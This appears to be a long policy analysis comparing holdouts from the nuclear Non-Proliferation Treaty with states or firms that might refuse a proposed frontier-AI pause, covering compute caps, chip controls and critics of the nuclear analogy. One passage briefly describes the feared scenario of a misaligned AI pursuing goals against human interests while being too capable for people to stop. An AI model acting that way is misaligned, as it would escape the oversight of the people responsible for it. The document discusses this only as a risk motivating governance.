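# Nuclear Holdouts and Frontier AI Pauses: What Would Recur and Where the Comparison Fails

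## What a holdout is, and what an AI pause would ask of one

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear arms. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and nearly every state now belongs to it. A handful never joined, and a few others joined only after they had built nuclear weapons. Researchers and campaigners have proposed an agreement with some of the same features for artificial intelligence. This agreement, called a pause, would halt or cap AI development beyond a stated limit, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. It would apply to frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at the time and the work of building better ones. Some governments or companies might refuse to join, and the states that refused the NPT may offer clues about what would happen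 then.

The nuclear case is an imperfect guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and lists the usual objections to them: nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy, private actors do much of the research on AI, and AI is hard to detect. Hatz replies that comparisons can be useful even where the two cases differ, because they can show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would probably fail for AI.

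### Holdouts, cheaters and leavers

A holdout is a state or company that is able to do what an agreement restricts and has not accepted the agreement. South Sudan is outside the NPT, but it has no realistic way of building a bomb, so it is not a holdout. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* reports an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimate that nearly 30 states could develop nuclear weapons. Most of them are parties to the treaty and have promised not to.

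With AI, a country may quickly go from being incapable to being a holdout. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes the typical danger as a country that was far behind, stayed outside the agreement, and then acquired enough chips to train a model as large as the agreement allows its members. Acquiring the chips makes that country a holdout, even if its policy has not changed.

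A cheater accepts an agreement and secretly breaks it. Iraq, for example, belonged to the NPT but ran a hidden weapons programme that IAEA inspectors missed until Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. India was a holdout. It never joined the NPT, so it broke no promise under the treaty when it exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The difference is practical as well as legal, because a cheater has to hide from inspectors it has agreed to admit, while a holdout never let them in.

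A member can also withdraw under Article X of the NPT if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were, but it does not need anyone's approval.

North Korea went through the whole sequence. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), it joined the NPT in December 1985, but the safeguards agreement that the treaty requires came into force only in April 1992. Until then, a 1977 agreement covered just two research facilities. Once inspections under the new agreement began, the agency's analysis suggested that North Korea had not declared all its plutonium. North Korea refused inspectors entry to two sites, announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw, and suspended the withdrawal in June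 with one day of the notice period left, according to the Arms Control Association. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium facilities. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea ordered the inspectors out that December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, counting only the one day left from 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. As of 2010, no other party had ever declared that it was leaving the treaty (International Peace Institute, 2010).

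North Korea's membership status is still disputed. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The Arms Control Association agrees that the procedure was questionable, but reads later UN and IAEA calls for North Korea to return as an admission that it is outside the treaty. Sources therefore give two membership figures, 190 without North Korea and 191 with it. North Korea's conduct is clearer than its legal status, because it broke the rules as a member, then left and built its arsenal.

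### The bargain inside the NPT

The NPT has two classes of member. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they alone must accept safeguards, which are IAEA inspections and accounting to check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in bombs.

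In exchange, all members keep the right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and undertake to share equipment, materials and know-how for it. Article VI adds a promise, with no deadline, to negotiate "in good faith" towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. Members also may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made for producing it, to any state outside the favoured five, including non-members, unless the material comes under safeguards. In theory at least, staying out of the treaty therefore restricts a state's access to nuclear supplies.

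The 1967 cutoff determines the terms on which a holdout can join. France and China had tested before it, so they could join in 1992 and keep their weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, India, Israel and Pakistan could join only as states without nuclear weapons, which means giving up the arsenals they already have. South Africa is the only country that built its own bombs outside the treaty, then gave them up and joined.

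| State | Weapons | Relation to the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| France | First test 1960 | Stayed out until 3 August 1992, then joined as a nuclear-weapon state |
| China | First test 1964 | Stayed out until 9 March 1992, then joined as a nuclear-weapon state |
| Israel | Secret capability from about 1967; does not acknowledge it | Never joined |
| India | First test 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | Has tested openly | Never joined |
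| South Africa | Built six devices in secret, then dismantled them | Joined on 10 July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state |
| North Korea | First test 2006 | Joined 1985; declared its withdrawal 2003 |

The dates for France and China match the list that a British minister gave Parliament, which survives in Hansard's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992).

Members meet roughly every five years to review how well the treaty's bargain is holding. The latest conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, after those in 2015 and 2022. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, went through four drafts and never put the last one forward for adoption. He did not say who had blocked it, according to AP's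 *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The United States blamed Iran, which was keeping inspectors away from nuclear sites the United States had bombed, while Iran blamed the attacks.

That quarrel was with a treaty member, not a holdout, and it was only part of the trouble. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure partly to the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious talk of disarmament. The drafting history supports this. By the fourth version, negotiators had dropped passages on no first use of nuclear weapons and on a successor to New START, the US–Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026. They had also dropped every mention of North Korea.

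None of this releases anyone from the treaty, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said on the day. But the disagreements have lasted. In *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, written in November for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) finds them in disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The next conference is due in 2031.

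### Nine states, against a forecast of twenty-five

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in its release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that these nine held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Six countries have built the bomb since Kennedy spoke (China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and South Africa gave it up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, and they gave those up too.

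Kennedy was drawing on a secret Defense Department study from a month earlier, which named the eight countries most likely to go nuclear within ten years. Two accounts of the list agree on China, India, Israel, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. The Arms Control Association gives the other two as Canada and Italy. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, gives them as Australia and South Africa in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. In either version, at least half of the eight never built a nuclear weapon. Neither version includes Pakistan or North Korea, which both built one.

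The forecasters were roughly right about which countries would be able to build a bomb, but they wrongly assumed that those countries would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it had the means. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. He credits the superpowers' protection of their allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and above all a growing norm against acquiring the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak in its early years, when France, China and several states with active weapons programmes were outside it.

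Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to limit AI. The number is small because many countries judged that they were better off without the bomb, but we can't infer from this whether governments and companies would judge the same about frontier AI.

### What a pause would restrict

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and forbids certain research.

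Training gives a model its abilities by repeatedly adjusting billions or trillions of numerical settings until the model does well on its training material. The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the total number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would not need approval. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times.

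A few ordinary computers can't do calculations on that scale, so developers buy specialised chips and run thousands of them together. An H100, the Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing capacity, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in a number format common in training. If half of that is useful work, sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ in a little over three weeks.

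The draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. Because the supply chain for such chips is concentrated, Scher and colleagues think a coalition could track new ones as they are made and find most of the old ones through sales records, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Robichaud also considers computing power the most likely choke point for AI, comparable to enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. But he cautions that an observer who locates a cluster of servers may still struggle to tell what it is doing.

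A limit on compute would not stop progress by itself, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, keeps improving. A model trained at 10²⁴ FLOP in a few years will be better than one trained at 10²⁴ today. Finke says that even a cap below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development. This is why the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the monitoring. The research ban looks harder to police than the compute limit, because inspectors can count chips, but for research the draft has to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

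A government that accepted all this would stop its largest training runs, open its data centres to inspectors and tell some of its scientists to drop their work. Most of the burden would fall on companies, through their own country's laws. In return, the country could go on using existing AI, and might get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Unlike the NPT, the draft has no class of member that may exceed the cap, although the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council in charge.

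Finke recommends giving members an NPT-style right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice instead of the NPT's three. The notice period is based on the fastest build-out of a frontier data centre to date, which took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider with new chips began to build one. Under this scheme, the extraordinary event most likely to lead a member to withdraw is a holdout catching up.

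### Three reasons to want one

People who support a pause have different aims, and a holdout would undermine some of those aims more than others.

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. They say learning how could take decades. They mainly fear misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals at odds with human interests and is too capable for people to stop. If they are right about the danger, a single outsider that builds such a system would defeat the purpose of a pause.

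Others would use a pause to gain time for safety work. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out what must be true before the cap can rise. One possible condition is that an expert council judges the risk to have fallen far enough, though governments might not accept the council's view of which risks count. A holdout undermines this kind of pause more gradually. The members have only until the outsider catches up, but even a short delay is useful if researchers use it well.

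The remaining aim is to slow down social and military disruption: mass unemployment, surveillance, or new capabilities that unsettle nuclear deterrence and tempt someone to strike first. Scher and colleagues, hoping for wider support, point out that a person can want this without believing that AI might escape human control. How much damage a holdout would do depends on the kind of disruption. A country could probably reduce the harm to its own workers whatever its neighbours did, but it could not stop a rival from developing weapons.

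### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding international pause on frontier AI exists. States have not agreed on a compute limit, and no inspectorate counts chips. Some proposals include draft articles, but Scher and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that the political will was missing. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and some developers paused parts of their own work during the year, but neither is an agreement that a third country could refuse to join. There are therefore no AI holdouts yet in the strict sense, and any claim about how they would behave is inferred from the proposals, from measurements of chips and models, and from what governments and companies have done so far.

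## The view that a coalition controlling the chips can tolerate outsiders

A pause would probably begin with only some governments taking part. Some advocates think it could still work, because only a few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs. In their view, if all the countries where those companies operate joined, countries that stayed out would be unable to build dangerous AI.

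Scher and colleagues built their draft agreement around this idea, and their institute, MIRI, defended it in a November 2025 post about states that refuse to join. Both documents still treat outsiders as a risk. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft opens with the claim that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods, and Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries to be effective. They can tolerate a country that has not signed only as long as it doesn't have the chips. This tolerance is much narrower than that of the NPT, which has lasted with nuclear-armed states outside it.

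### How the scheme would work

The coalition begins with the United States and China, which form an Executive Council under Article III of the draft. The council can act only when both agree, and either country can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this to former enemies forming a defensive alliance against an urgent common threat. As the comparison shows, the plan relies on the large assumption that leaders in both countries would fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

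Members then stop their own work. Article IV caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues added the lower limit because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. Nobody can recall a published model, but a limit on retraining makes it harder to improve one much. For medium-sized runs, from 10²² FLOP upwards, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list.

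Next, members gather the chips. Article V gives each member 120 days to find every cluster above the sixteen-H100 limit, place it in a declared facility and submit a register. The member must then update the register every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and can still run existing models on them. Inspectors continuously check how the chips are used (Article VII), and a member must give 14 days' notice before moving any (Article V).

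Under Article VI of the draft, members can normally sell AI chips to one another, but there is a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Even between members, a sale of chipmaking equipment needs the agreement of the whole council, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Members could sell outsiders advanced non-AI chips, including modern phone processors, only with the technical body's authorisation, so a country that stayed out might risk much more than its AI industry.

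Article VIII, paragraph 4 forbids members to assist prohibited research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it or by supplying tools for it. Scher and colleagues had in mind projects split between countries, such as one in which a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. MIRI adds that the obligation would still apply to people who go abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue banned work would risk arrest.

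In return, a member may own and run AI chips under supervision, which Article I denies to everyone else. MIRI also proposes giving members access to the coalition's clusters for socially useful applications, and offering poorer members technical help and cost-sharing. Under the draft, though, a non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member country over the internet and get some of the benefit without joining. Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could ban this too.

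If an outside project went ahead regardless, Article XII would allow members to escalate from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

### Why so few countries can make the chips

The plan depends on AI chips being hard to make. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them and relies mainly on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to manufacture them. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from a single generation of its technology, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can support. Printing the chips' tiny circuits requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data quickly enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American company, dominate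 that market.

An outsider would have to reproduce all these steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. On this measure, AI chips should be easier to withhold than nuclear equipment.

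Taiwan's position is awkward because it has the most important factory in the chip supply chain and China disputes its status. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is also outside the NPT, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Withholding new chips does not remove the ones outsiders already own. MIRI expects this stock to become less useful over time, as chips break down with use and newer ones make them obsolete. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip typically works for only a few years. Belfield also thinks advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because a company that stops buying new generations soon cannot compete.

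Article VIII of the draft weakens the point about obsolescence because it bans research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Old chips become obsolete when someone designs better ones, so if members kept to the ban, an outsider's chips would fall behind much more slowly than they do now. The chips would still wear out, and the outsider could not replace them, but wearing out could take years.

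A modest stock of chips can do a lot in that time. A hundred H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in about four months, using the low-precision arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, which is about twice as fast as the common training format. Passing the cap does not produce a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows where the danger begins. But on the same assumptions, ten thousand H100s would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which, as Belfield wrote in 2024, governments were starting to apply special scrutiny. A coalition could probably tolerate an outsider with a few hundred ageing chips, but it could not as safely tolerate one with tens of thousands. MIRI accordingly calls it vital that countries with very large stocks join.

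### The damage outsiders could still do

MIRI concedes that the coalition would have to keep monitoring even countries with no interest in superintelligence. The burden would be heaviest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. Small countries with little intelligence capacity might stay out just to avoid this work. MIRI answers that the United States, China and other large economies would join early and pay for most of the early monitoring.

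Researchers could also move to countries outside the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A group that small is fairly easy to keep track of, but hiring only a few of them would help an outside programme a great deal. The coalition would interview researchers and check where they work. MIRI also proposes that the coalition pay former AI developers to do safer research, so that a rival government would have to outbid it. Governments did something similar in 1994, when they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

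A member government might cheat by moving secret research to a country outside the coalition. MIRI worries as much about the effect on trust as about the research itself. Members who suspect one another of running projects abroad have less reason to keep their own restrictions.

An AI company in a non-member country could also undercut companies inside the coalition, because it would not have to pay for inspections or obey the research ban. Companies that expected this would lobby their governments not to join. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members. This would protect companies' sales within the coalition, but they would still face cheaper competitors in every country that had not joined.

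The most dangerous outsider is one that looks close to success. Members with their own chips might doubt that the coalition could stop it, and might then abandon the agreement and join the race. The coalition therefore has to keep outsiders short of chips, and its members have to believe that it is succeeding. That belief could weaken as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, although MIRI thinks a country short of computing power would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

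### Two versions that are not pauses

Other writers have proposed using the same supply chain to enforce safety rules instead of a halt. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to be following its safeguards, a condition modeled on the NPT's rule for nuclear supplies. Developers in those states could still train frontier models.

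The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough to found Belfield's version. They would have a selfish reason to enforce it, since none of them would want to sell chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules. Belfield's embargo is also narrower than the one in MIRI's draft, restricting only the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. He cites an estimate that such chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. He still expects resentment from large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and the same complaint of unfairness that the NPT has drawn for dividing its members into two classes.

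In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) puts more weight on rewards. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to keep dangerous systems away from non-members. The benefits could include cash, computing capacity or subsidised access to AI models. O'Keefe sees a risk that a country could accept chips or a model's trained parameters, then leave the coalition and keep them.

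He also points out that AI chips have far more peaceful uses than highly enriched uranium. This strengthens the threat to withhold them, since an outsider would lose more. It also makes the embargo harder to defend, because the coalition would be denying hospitals and businesses a useful technology to stop a few large training runs.

### The assumption that China has joined

These proposals differ on whether China, the country that matters most, would be a member. China is a founder in MIRI's scheme. Belfield thinks his AI agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, given US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to American export controls and Western fears of spying. O'Keefe leaves the question open.

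MIRI's strongest claim is that an outside country would find it "virtually impossible" to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, but it makes this claim only for a coalition that includes the United States, its close allies and China. China is the most capable potential holdout. Its AI companies are closest behind the American ones, and its chip industry already makes some notable AI chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough estimates from 2025, but they suggest that China's membership would add a good deal of time before anyone caught up, even if the coalition didn't deny chips to anyone.

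The pressure that MIRI proposes putting on other countries would also work less well on China. MIRI reasons that most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both, so refusing to join would be costly for them. If China itself refused, the coalition would lose the leverage that comes from trade with China.

The United States imposed export controls on chips to China in October 2022. Two years later, Belfield judged that they had mostly succeeded and that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". Washington has since relaxed the controls. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* describes an American official defending the approval of some Nvidia exports to China while presenting a plan to secure the chip supply chain with allies. A supply-chain coalition is clearly possible,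 but this one exists to win a technological race, and its leader is allowing chip sales to its main rival.

Countries seem willing to join American-led groupings of this kind. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar, which have little else in common diplomatically, joined the same one within 48 hours in January 2026. But that grouping helps its members build AI, and joining one that made them stop would be much harder.

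Even if China joined a pause, it could leave. Article XV of the draft agreement requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. This would require cooperation from a government that has just decided the agreement threatens its supreme interests. The council would be little help, because it needs consensus to order a special inspection, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each power could permanently shut down the other's chips, but they left it out of the draft.

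MIRI's argument is therefore much stronger for third countries than for China. If the two leading powers and their suppliers agreed, a country outside the agreement would struggle to obtain enough chips to compete. Control of the chips does not explain why China would agree, so MIRI relies on China's leaders coming to fear superintelligence.

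## The view that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong model for AI

The chip coalition depends on advanced chips serving the same role for AI that enriched uranium and plutonium serve for nuclear weapons. Some critics say they can't, and that governments should stop looking to nuclear non-proliferation as a model. Lauren Kahn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argue this in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They were responding to people such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had cited the IAEA as an example for AI.

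Kahn and Horowitz argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it has no ingredient as easy to withhold as bomb fuel, and that its strategic value rises gradually. They are arguing against an agreement modeled on the NPT, which has two classes of member and controls on supplies. A pause could take other forms, so their argument might not rule one out even if it rules out an NPT for AI.

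### A technology with too many uses

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and Kahn and Horowitz consider weapons the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology. AI has uses in almost every industry. Armed forces are building it into weapons, but Kahn and Horowitz expect most applications to be either commercial or more mundane military ones, such as software that helps officers make decisions.

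The NPT promises its members help with peaceful nuclear work, which requires some way of telling it from weapons work. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* that governments can do this because a country can run imported fuel through a light-water reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has arrangements along these lines with nearly 50 countries. Klyman and Piliero find no similar dividing line in AI, where a model that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

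Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who has written a history of the IAEA, says the nuclear line was never so clear. Her essay *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, on a website of RWTH Aachen University, argues that most proliferation crises centred on opposing views of where the line was. States drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiations, and they settled for the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The nuclear trade supports her account. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, written after the 1973 oil crisis, describes countries exporting entire fuel-cycle facilities to win market share. A full fuel cycle can include the enrichment and reprocessing that Klyman and Piliero associate with bomb-making.

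If negotiators could draw a line for nuclear technology, they could draw one for AI too, such as a cap on training compute. A cap applies whatever the model is for, so inspectors don't have to judge a developer's purpose. But it also stops useful models, such as medical ones, along with dangerous ones. AI's many uses therefore undermine the NPT's exchange of peaceful help for military restraint, and they make a pause expensive, mainly in lost profits and growth, but they don't make it unworkable.

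### Chips as a substitute for plutonium

A resource is excludable if whoever controls it can keep others from getting it. Plutonium and enriched uranium are highly excludable, and Kahn and Horowitz think AI has nothing comparable. They accept that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate the chip supply chain, but point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. They also expect this dominance to be temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop substitutes, and expertise slightly behind the most advanced is already spreading quickly.

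Algorithmic progress is another problem for chip controls, and anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model indefinitely. Kahn and Horowitz add that states will have less reason to accumulate controlled chips if free models only slightly behind the best are good enough for most business and military purposes.

This seems to contradict Belfield, who found that the chip supply chain has fewer manufacturers at many steps than the nuclear trade. But a supply chain that is very concentrated today may not stay that way. Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips encourages smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into training with less compute. Writing in 2024, he judged that the smuggling was small. He also expected frontier training to become too expensive for almost everyone. He calculated that by 2030 the largest run might use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which would take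 tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about five gigawatts of power.

A pause would remove much of this protection. The cost of reaching the frontier rises only while the leaders keep building larger models. If they stop, an outsider has to pass a fixed limit, and better algorithms let it do more with each chip. Belfield's scheme has less of this problem because it allows supervised frontier training to continue. He concedes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or larger training runs stopped producing better models.

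Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, take this argument further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say that the main techniques for building AI are well known and that a rival state can match the best models within months. They call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it. They predict that governments trying to prevent this would have to keep adding controls, such as licences for new models and restrictions on open-weight ones. The prediction is fair, because MIRI's draft already includes a research ban and monitoring of individual scientists.

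Some of the critics' concessions help the case for a pause, however. Klyman and Piliero regard compute as the one aspect of AI that governments can control, because few countries make the necessary chips. They think stopping a model's spread becomes next to impossible only after a developer has built it, and a pause would take effect before then. Kahn and Horowitz likewise accept that export controls buy time, and say the question is how to use it. People who want a pause for safety research could agree with that. The weakness of chips as a chokepoint is a serious objection to a pause that would last decades or leave out a major chipmaking country, but a weaker objection to a pause of a few years.

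### The NPT as a cartel

Kahn and Horowitz describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". Its members supply countries that want nuclear energy and refuse those that want weapons. Such a cartel works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Kahn and Horowitz conclude that a cartel for AI would fail because they think AI has no equivalent.

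Research on the nuclear trade supports their account of how such cartels work. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, published in International Security, argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when suppliers form a cartel. Without one, suppliers compete for sales and buyers play them off against each other. The article uses this to explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. It also predicts that suppliers will find it harder to cooperate as competition between great powers grows. Members of a chip coalition could likewise start undercutting one another long before outsiders learned to make their own chips. Washington's approval of some Nvidia sales to China shows how strong the temptation to sell is.

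Historians also use the word "cartel" for the NPT itself, meaning a club of nuclear powers that imposed unequal rules on everyone else. The usual alternative is to call it a grand bargain, because the nuclear powers made promises in return. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a third account, "superpower collusion", which Röhrlich discusses in *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017). Washington and Moscow could have pushed for the treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. They eventually worked together to share the burden of enforcement and to keep each other from taking advantage.

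Hal Brands, another reviewer in the forum, takes from Coe and Vaynman that this collusion works only if most states comply voluntarily, and that they do so partly because they expect the great powers to restrain their rivals. If that is right, Kahn and Horowitz have explained only part of the regime's success. Control over supplies kept some countries from getting the bomb, but many others chose not to pursue it because they thought their neighbours wouldn't either. An AI pause could rely on the same reassurance even if its control of chips was imperfect. That reassurance would not stop a government that wanted advanced AI whatever its neighbours did.

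### A pause would bind the leaders

In *On Treaties, Nuclear Weapons, and AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous contributor DAL argues against copying the NPT for AI. DAL's central argument is that the treaty worked because the great powers could keep the nuclear weapons they already had and did not have to give up anything important. The disarmament promise in Article VI would have required them to give up a great deal, and they have not kept it. An AI pause would place the largest demands on the United States and China, the countries with the most to give up.

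This is a good reason not to treat the NPT as evidence that leading powers will restrain themselves. The earlier Baruch Plan, which the United States sponsored in the 1940s, did ask the leader to give something up. Countries would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous work. Hatz reports that, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. China might see a pause that froze AI development while the United States was ahead much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

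Great powers have accepted limits on their own forces in other treaties, though. Finke compares eight sets of agreements, including the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited what leading powers could have. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) also cites past arms control agreements as precedents for a halt. These treaties are a closer match than the NPT for a pause between Washington and Beijing. But DAL points out that US–Russian nuclear agreements have left both sides with arsenals so large that a few hundred hidden warheads would change little. Under a low cap on AI, hidden capacity would matter more because neither side would have a large permitted stock.

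Finke's proposed pause also has few ways to hold the great powers to it. He assumes that they cannot shut down each other's chips, so their main reason to comply is the damage that a violation would do to their reputation. He relies on fear to compensate for this weak enforcement. In his account, states accepted IAEA inspections because they believed that nuclear war would be an unacceptable disaster, and he assumes that governments willing to negotiate over AI would feel similarly about it. A government that felt this way would not be giving up something it wanted, and it would still want everyone else to stop.

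Many of the works that Hatz reviews find no such agreement about AI, and contrast this with the reaction to Hiroshima. Röhrlich considers the story about Hiroshima too simple. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they couldn't stop the weapons from spreading, and the first international nuclear authority wasn't set up until more than a decade after the war. A lack of consensus now therefore doesn't rule out a pause later, but if AI progresses as currently expected, supporters of a pause may not have ten years to wait.

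### Value that rises by degrees

According to Kahn and Horowitz, even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so what matters is whether it has one. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much this threshold matters. They group AI with technologies such as electricity and the combustion engine, whose value depends on how well they work. On this view, a country does not "get" AI at any single moment, so there is no close equivalent of the first bomb for a treaty to prevent.

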